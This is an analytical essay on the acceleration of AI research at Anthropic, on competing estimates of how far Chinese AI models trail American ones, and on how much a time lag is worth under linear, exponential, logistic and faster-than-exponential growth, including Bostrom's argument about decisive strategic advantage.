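In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5-fold or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7-fold in its later documentation for Haiku 5.5.

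METR published its own assessment on 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae adds that METR widens the range to between 1.3 and 3 times when it includes other sources of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

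This is compatible with Anthropic's August statement, because METR compared the present pace with the past and Anthropic compared it with a world without AI help. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic would work at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI then makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or somewhat more if the old pace already included some AI help.

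METR's finding depends on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

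METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial reason to make its progress look fast. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

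Staff surveys give much higher figures. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought in informal polls. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55 per cent of the work 12-fold would double the overall pace, so even an honest answer of 12 could fit METR's estimate.

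The acceleration also surprised people who follow the field closely. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8 per cent chance. Mowshowitz reports that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

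Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, and he took this as a reason to slow down. In July he had signed an open letter with more than a thousand employees of AI companies. The signers warned, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has promised a report on where it stands.

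Naam had argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR's report weakens that argument, though it covers only Anthropic. But work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, described in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, supports his argument about diminishing returns. They agree that progress has accelerated but conclude that each further gain costs more and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

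The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI became extremely good at mathematics within about three years, and that AI research similarly rewards persistence with many small problems. The comparison works best for improvements that, like formal proofs, a computer can check with little time or computation. Finding out whether a new way of training a large model works may take weeks on thousands of chips.

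Faster AI research might also improve only some abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automating AI research would soon lead to AI that is superhuman in every field. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think rapid progress is more likely in work whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A country could then gain a large lead in finding software flaws without a similar lead in running factories.

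METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the investigation. After its report, several forecasters moved their predictions earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance at somewhat under 50 per cent that a superhuman AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and warns that others are treating arrival that year as the default.

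A doubling of speed could come from a self-sustaining loop or from a weaker one that multiplies the effect of adding researchers and chips. Only a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. A slowdown in the supply of chips would therefore be the best test, but Anthropic's supply had not slowed during the year METR examined.

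## How far China is behind the United States, and why estimates differ

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from a couple of weeks to about nine months. Most are based on test results. They differ because the analysts chose different tests, counted time in different ways and did not always compare the same models.

### Two ways to count a lag

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two lags. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

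Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some index and gains 15 points a year, while the follower gains 12:

backward-looking lag = 8 / 15 = 0.53 years, or 6.4 months

forward-looking lag = 8 / 12 = 0.67 years, or 8 months

The two lags are equal only if both countries improve at the same rate. In the eight months the follower takes to reach the leader's present level, it gains 8 points while the leader gains another 10, so the gap grows from 8 points to 10.

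Most published figures are backward-looking, because they can be calculated from past results without forecasting the follower's progress. But the backward-looking lag does not change when the leader jumps ahead. If the leader in the example released a model tomorrow that was 10 points better, it would still have passed the follower's level 6.4 months ago. The follower, however, would need 18 months instead of 8 to reach the leader's level.

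### One model, several lags

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using early benchmark results. That put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. The lag is 4.4 months if measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, the better of the two, and 5.3 months if measured from GPT-5.3-Codex. Drawing a straight line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gives a lag of 6.1 months.

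The analyst also compared K3 with American models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models.

| How scaling01 measured it | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath alone | more than 7 months |

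All five rows describe the same model in the week of its release. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. The ECI covers a wider range of tasks. Scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI a better guide to general ability. A company that wants a coding assistant might therefore reasonably use the shorter lag, but a government assessing how close a rival is to the frontier should use the longer one.

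K3's ECI score is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from May, the bottom of that range would put K3 level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The top would put it level with GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old.

The forward-looking lag is longer. Scaling01 estimates that Claude Mythos Preview would score 161 and that Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 90 per cent range is 8.7 to 14.4 months. If Moonshot maintains its own rate of progress, which is faster than that of China as a whole, it would get there in 8.6 months. The score of 161 is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, so these forecasts involve one more estimate than the backward-looking figures.

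Moonshot's own results made K3 look even closer to the American models. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old, on 19. It beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or the use of very long documents.

Some observers concluded that China had caught up with the United States. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

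### The lag grows between releases

A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model and then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the ECI, slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from that March. It was about four months behind. Three later Chinese flagships, the last of them DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, scored about the same, so the lag behind Gemini 2.5 Pro had doubled to eight months by then.

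K3's rank also fell. Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. A single comparison made soon after a Chinese release can therefore make China look closer than it usually is.

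An average over several years is safer to rely on than a single comparison. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index in those years was American.

Even measurements of past lags can change when Epoch AI re-estimates its index. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by nearly two points and OpenAI's o3's by half a point, although neither model had changed. The difference between these increases equals about a month of progress at the frontier.

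### CAISI's eight months

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests rather than relying on developers' results. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave the five areas equal weight. It adds that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about this much.

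DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On this scale, which works like the ECI, a difference of 400 points means that the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are ten times as high. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ratio is:

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

What a fourteenfold difference in odds looks like depends on how hard the task is.

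| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The American model almost always succeeds at tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, but hardly anyone would notice a difference between the two on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves 99 times in 100.

In CAISI's results, the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on the test. Both models scored 96 per cent on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition for school pupils, which on its own would suggest that China had caught up. On PortBench, a test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 per cent. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32 per cent.

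The fourteenfold ratio applies to a single task of a given difficulty. Across all the hacking challenges, the ratio of the two models' odds was only about five. Most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither solves, which brings their average scores closer together.

In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months.

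In cybersecurity, a short lag still left a large capability gap. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. American models had improved so fast at this kind of work that a model matching the best of February could still be far below the best of April.

K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity but was still well behind the strongest models, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none.

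The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test shows only that K3 can attack small, badly protected systems by itself. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and did not convert the results into a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

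### Stanford's "effectively closed"

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to State of AI, which publishes an annual review of the field. The index put the gap at 2.7 per cent.

That percentage comes from a leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one. The ratings predict how often it should win:

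1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Voters should therefore prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 comparisons out of 100. This advantage is small, but expressing it as 2.7 per cent is not meaningful, because the rating scale, like the ECI, has an arbitrary zero. A 39-point gap of 2.7 per cent implies ratings of around 1,450. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's rating would not change the predicted votes, but it would turn the same gap into more than 8 per cent.

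Stanford and CAISI use the same formula, in which a 400-point lead means tenfold odds, but they apply it to different outcomes. Stanford's 39-point gap gives the American model odds of 1.25 to 1 of winning a vote, while CAISI's scores give GPT-5.5 fourteen times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a task.

Most people ask questions that both models can answer, so their votes depend largely on style and small differences in quality. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two long technical answers is correct. "Effectively closed" fairly describes what an ordinary user would notice, but the votes reveal little about performance on tasks at the limit of what the best models can do.

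A Bloomberg Intelligence report from October 2026 has a similar weakness. It put the gap at 3 per cent, based on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). LiveBench scores at least have a true zero, but the gap looks larger when the models are compared by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 and Anthropic's 16.6, a difference of 14 per cent. Neither percentage measures how many months apart the models are.

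### Who chooses the tests

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro appeared level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind, so the choice of tests accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

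Developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well. Scores may also be high because of contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model can partly remember them. CAISI tries to avoid this by including non-public tests, such as PortBench and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro only 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, but 16 points behind on PortBench. This difference is less suspicious than it first looks, because OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini had nearly the same results.

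| Test | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (not public) | 41% | 44% | 60% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% |

A simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench does. Contamination could still have raised DeepSeek's public scores, but only if it raised OpenAI's by about as much. CAISI's comparison is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek chose benchmarks that made its model look better, but weak evidence that it trained on the answers.

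Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's secret tests. In May, CAISI promised to describe PortBench in detail later, but its July report gave only a short description and the tasks remained private. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to win. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates".

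However, American models also have large leads on the hacking challenges and ExploitBench, which are public rather than secret. CAISI chose its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. It ran the Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings, and it gave GLM-5.2 Z.ai's own instructions for mathematics problems. Without those instructions, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Epoch AI, which has no connection with CAISI, puts the average gap at seven months, close to CAISI's eight.

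CAISI weights each area equally, which is still a matter of judgment. Cybersecurity makes up a fifth of its May comparison, and the gap there is unusually wide. Someone who cares mostly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue for a shorter lag.

### Models the public can't use

Most estimates compare models by release date, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Opus 4.6, released in February, and put the lag by release date at under two months. The commenter thought the true lag was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos by then and Moonshot had probably released K2.6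 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

The comment mixes up the capability gap with the backward-looking lag. Mythos Preview is far better than K2.6, so its existence in February shows how large the capability gap was, but not when American developers first had a model as good as K2.6. The backward-looking lag depends on that date, and therefore on how long Anthropic had been using Opus 4.6 before February. Scaling01 makes the same point about K3, whose backward-looking lag is the same whether or not Mythos Preview is counted. The analyst thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag.

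Chinese companies might also delay releasing finished models, and nobody outside those companies knows for how long. If American and Chinese companies waited equally long between finishing a model and releasing it, the gap between release dates would equal the actual lag.

Access also affects the comparison. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with some of their safeguards switched off, because otherwise the models would have refused many of the hacking tasks. Members of the public can't switch these safeguards off. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did not refuse any of the ten exploit tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. CAISI's cyber results therefore measure what each country's developers have built, but the best model available to a hacker without special access may well be Chinese.

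### Whether the lag is shrinking

China's lag on Epoch AI's index has no clear trend. It averaged seven months up to the end of 2025, and scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, and Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six. The differences between these estimates are small enough that a new release or a change of method could explain them.

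Open-weight models may have fallen slightly further behind closed models. This lag overlaps with China's lag behind the United States because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates the lag at four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. The average gap rose from 7 to 8 ECI points. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag in September.

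The estimates of four months and 8 points are not very consistent with each other. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month estimate might include only closed models that an open model has already matched, which would leave out the ones that take longest to match. Kimi K2.6, for example, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so it was five to eight months behind.

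The best evidence for a shrinking gap is Bloomberg Intelligence's LiveBench comparison, in which the gap fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October. But only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and the October figure came soon after a Chinese release. By late November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47.

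Part of that 18-point difference arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests to its index on which Chinese models did worse. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap on the same company's index at 11 to 12 points. It also reported that K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to match an American model on a separate measure, Progress Index v1. Three months is short, but its significance depends on how far that American model was below the frontier.

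The longest of the 2026 estimates, nine months, is a projection. Tom's Hardware uses it to describe how far China could fall behind if new restrictions slow its developers. No test has yet shown a lag that long for the best Chinese model at the end of 2026.

Trend lines also give conflicting forecasts. Scaling01's lines for American and Chinese models cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, after which Chinese models would be ahead, but they never cross on the ECI. Scaling01 suggests that the faster Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index may have come partly from training aimed at the skills it tests. The ECI is the better basis for a forecast because it covers more kinds of work, but a line through a few recent models is weak evidence about 2027 on either index.

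Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, finds it odd in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up when general benchmarks always put it months behind. Qian thinks they confuse model capability with other Chinese strengths, such as electricity supply and the number of engineers. This confusion explains some of the talk about a closing gap, but not the LiveBench results. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) raises the opposite puzzle, that American companies have far more resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

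China has stayed about four to eight months behind the United States for most of 2026. It has not caught up, and the US lead in months has not grown much. The capability gap can still grow while the lag stays the same. If the frontier advances by 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. At 18 points a year, scaling01's estimate for Anthropic even without Mythos Preview, the same lag equals more than 10 points.

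## What a lag of given length is worth under each growth curve

A lag of seven months can mean a slight capability gap or an enormous one, depending on how fast capability is growing and on which curve. Suppose that two countries follow the same curve and that the follower always stays a time *L* behind. If the leader's capability at time *t* is *h*(*t*), the follower's is *h*(*t* − *L*), because the follower can do now what the leader could do *L* ago. There are two simple ways to express the gap between them:

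difference = h(t) − h(t − L)

ratio = h(t) / h(t − L)

All the results below assume that *L* stays fixed. In reality it may not, since followers can copy and leaders can pull away.

### The gap on each of the four curves

On a linear curve, the leader adds the same amount, *a*, every year, so a follower L years behind always trails by a × L. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1 as both grow, because the difference stays fixed.

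On an exponential curve with doubling time *D*, the starting value and the date both cancel out of the ratio:

2^(t/D) / 2^((t − L)/D) = 2^(L/D)

Under exponential growth, a fixed time lag keeps the leader ahead by a constant factor. The absolute gap therefore doubles whenever the leader's capability does.

A logistic curve is almost exponential while both countries are far below the ceiling, so the ratio starts close to 2^(L/D). As growth slows, the ratio falls towards 1. The difference first rises, then shrinks towards zero. It is largest when the leader is L/2 past the inflection point and the follower is L/2 short of it. Near the ceiling, the follower is still L behind, but the two countries' models are almost equally good.

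The simplest faster-than-exponential curve is h(t) = c / (T − t), where *c* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower's curve reaches infinity *L* later, so its capability is c / (T − t + L). Dividing one by the other gives:

ratio = (T − t + L) / (T − t) = 1 + L / (T − t)

With a lag of seven months, the leader is 10 per cent more capable than the follower when *T* is 70 months away, twice as capable when *T* is seven months away, and eight times as capable when *T* is one month away. For steeper curves of this type, in which (T − t) is raised to a power *k*, these ratios are also raised to the power *k*.

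The table applies a seven-month lag to the earlier examples of the four shapes, which all start at one hour and reach about two hours after a year.

| Shape | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 4 years | Difference after 1 year | Difference after 4 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 hours | 0.6 hours | Difference constant, ratio falls to 1 |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 hours | 5.3 hours | Ratio constant, difference keeps growing |
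| Logistic | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 hours | 1.0 hours | Difference vanishes, ratio falls to 1 |
| Faster than exponential | 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 hours | 113 hours | Both grow without limit |

After one year the lead is worth about the same on every curve, so someone who doesn't yet know which curve AI is on can't use the present gap to predict what the same lag will be worth later.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the last two exponential results to national economies. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same exponential rate, that ratio will hold. On a faster-than-exponential curve, the larger economy also grows faster. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and would reach infinity in 20 years. The smaller would take 40 years, so it is 20 years behind. By the formula, the larger would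 be three times the size of the smaller after ten years and five times after 15.

This assumes that each economy grows from its own output alone. Forethought points out that countries trade, so a trading bloc is often the better unit to compare. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries and they traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. Under the same formula, a leading country can therefore lose ground if its rivals' combined economy is larger than its own.

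### Seven months in time horizons and in index points

Epoch AI estimates that China's lag averaged seven months up to the end of 2025. If time horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's original trend, this lag keeps the leader's horizon at twice the follower's. The ratio rises to 3.4 with a doubling time of about four months, the figure scaling01 uses, and to 5.3 with METR's 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024.

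The table also includes the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure. Each figure is the leader's horizon divided by the follower's.

| Doubling time | 7-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 3.4 | 8 | 64 |
| 89 days | 5.3 | 17 | 295 |

Doubling the lag squares the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's, so a long lead is worth far more than a short one if the doubling time is short. Small errors in the doubling time also have large effects. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its old tasks and 89 days on its new ones. Using the new estimate instead of the old one raises the leader's horizon from 3.9 to 5.3 times the follower's for a seven-month lag, and from about 100 to nearly 300 times for a 24-month lag.

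On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier rises by 14 to 15 points a year. A seven-month lag is therefore a gap of 8 or 9 points for as long as that pace holds. Measured in time horizons, the same lag is a gap in hours that keeps growing. If horizons double every four months and the leader's is 16 hours, the follower's is about 5, a gap of 11 hours. A year later they are 128 and 38 hours, a gap of 90.

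The two results agree because the ECI tracks the logarithm of the horizon, so a constant ratio appears on it as a constant difference:

log h(t) − log h(t − L) = (L/D) × log 2

The date, *t*, does not appear on the right-hand side. At 15 points a year, a seven-month lag is 8.75 points. At Epoch AI's five points per doubling, that is 1.75 doublings, which gives a ratio of 2^1.75, or about 3.4, the same as in the table.

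Exponential growth alone is therefore not enough to show that a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable every year. The argument also needs a reason to care about the difference in hours rather than the ratio, or evidence that growth is faster than exponential. A company that sells AI work by the hour might care about the difference. In a contest that depends on relative strength, a constant ratio gives the leader the same advantage every year.

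A large ratio of horizons also makes less difference on any single task than the ratio might suggest. If the leader's and the follower's success rates both fell with task length as steeply as METR found for GPT-5, then on a task that the follower completes half the time, the leader would succeed in 64 per cent of attempts at a ratio of 2, 73 per cent at 3.4, and 80 per cent at 5.3.

These advantages are smaller than the one CAISI found between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the leader had a 93 per cent success rate on tasks that the follower completed 50 per cent of the time. This is probably partly because human working time is only a rough guide to difficulty, which flattens METR's curve.

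Under the other growth curves, these figures would change within two years. The table applies a seven-month lag to three of the earlier projections, which start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. In the exponential projection, the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Curve | Ratio at the end of 2026 | Ratio at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off at 50 hours | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| Exponential | 3.1 | 3.1 |
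| Each doubling 10 per cent shorter | 3.7 | 7.2 |

On the levelling curve, a seven-month lead would be worth about six hours of horizon at the end of 2027, with the leader at 46 hours and the follower at 40. On the accelerating curve, the leader would be at about 1,800 hours and the follower at about 250.

### Being first to a particular capability

Some advantages depend only on whether a country's AI can do one particular thing, such as break into a certain kind of system. If this requires capability *X*, and the follower reaches *X* a time *L* after the leader, then the leader is the only one with the capability for exactly *L*. This is true whatever the shape of the curve, unless *X* lies above the ceiling of a logistic curve, in which case neither country reaches it.

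Anthropic predicts that an American model released in 2028 would have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. This follows directly from a lag of 12 to 24 months and would be just as true if AI improved linearly.

The curve does determine how many such thresholds the leader passes before the follower reaches the first of them. Take tasks that need a working week (40 hours), and tasks that need a working month (about 170 hours). Going from one to the other takes 2.1 doublings. With a lag of seven months:

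- At a doubling time of seven months, the leader needs about 15 months to get from week-long to month-long tasks. The follower can do week-long tasks after seven, and for the next seven or eight months neither country has passed a threshold that the other hasn't.
- At four months, the leader needs a little over eight months. The follower catches up on week-long tasks about a month before the leader moves on.
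- At 89 days, the leader needs about six months. It can do month-long tasks before the follower can do week-long ones, and for about a month it has both capabilities to itself.

Faster growth therefore makes the leader's exclusive periods overlap, so it can use several new capabilities together against a rival that has none of them. It doesn't lengthen the exclusive period for any single capability. The number of capabilities the leader holds exclusively at one time keeps rising on a faster-than-exponential curve, but falls to zero on a logistic curve as the leader runs out of new thresholds to pass.

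If the two countries improve at different rates, the leader has a capability to itself for the length of the forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower will take to match it. This is longer than the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. For Claude Mythos Preview, scaling01 put the forward-looking lag at 11 months.

### Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the transition

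The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of this argument in chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. His answer depends on how the project's lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the first project finishes before the second begins, but if it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time.

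*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that the leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite only months after the Soviet Union.

Suppose a country has a six-month lead and the transition multiplies capability a thousandfold. The table compares the two countries when the leader finishes the transition. The accelerating curve is the simple one above, c / (T − t).

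| Length of transition | Follower's position | Ratio, linear | Ratio, exponential | Ratio, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Three months from starting | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 3 years | Five-sixths of the way through | 1.2 | 3.2 | 170 |
| 30 years | 59/60 of the way through | 1.02 | 1.1 | 18 |

The three-month transition is the clearest case for a decisive advantage. The leader has superintelligence for three months before the follower reaches human-level AI, and for another three before the follower reaches superintelligence too. In the 30-year transition with exponential growth, the leader finishes only about 12 per cent ahead, which fits Bostrom's view that a slow transition would leave several projects close together.

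*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Bostrom's ranges for the length of a takeoff: minutes to days if fast, months to years if moderate, and decades to centuries if slow. Takeoffs of three months and three years both count as moderate, but a six-month lead is longer than the first and only a sixth as long as the second. Knowing whether a lead is longer than the takeoff is therefore more informative than knowing whether the takeoff is fast or slow.

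The total length of a transition can also mislead, as the accelerating column shows. Even in a 30-year transition, the leader finishes with 18 times the follower's capability, because most of the growth comes at the end. In the last six months, the leader goes from 57 times its starting capability to 1,000 times.

Bostrom gives an example in which the transition to superintelligence takes a year and one project has a six-month lead. AI takes nine months to reach the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and only three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches that point. If the transition took three years in the same proportions, the steep part after that point would last nine months, and a follower six months behind would be three months into it when the leader finished. The value of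 a lead therefore depends on how it compares with the length of the steepest part of the transition, which nobody knows in advance.

In every cell of the table, only the leader has finished superintelligence for six months. The ratio shows how much stronger the leader is at the start of that period, but not how large the ratio would have to be for the advantage to be decisive.

The transition can also be measured in economic output. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At the present pace of about 30 years per doubling, an economy six months ahead of another on the same curve is 1.2 per cent larger. With a four-year doubling it would be 9 per cent larger, and with a one-year doubling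 41 per cent. These gaps are much smaller than those in time horizons, because time horizons have grown faster than even an economy that doubles in a year.

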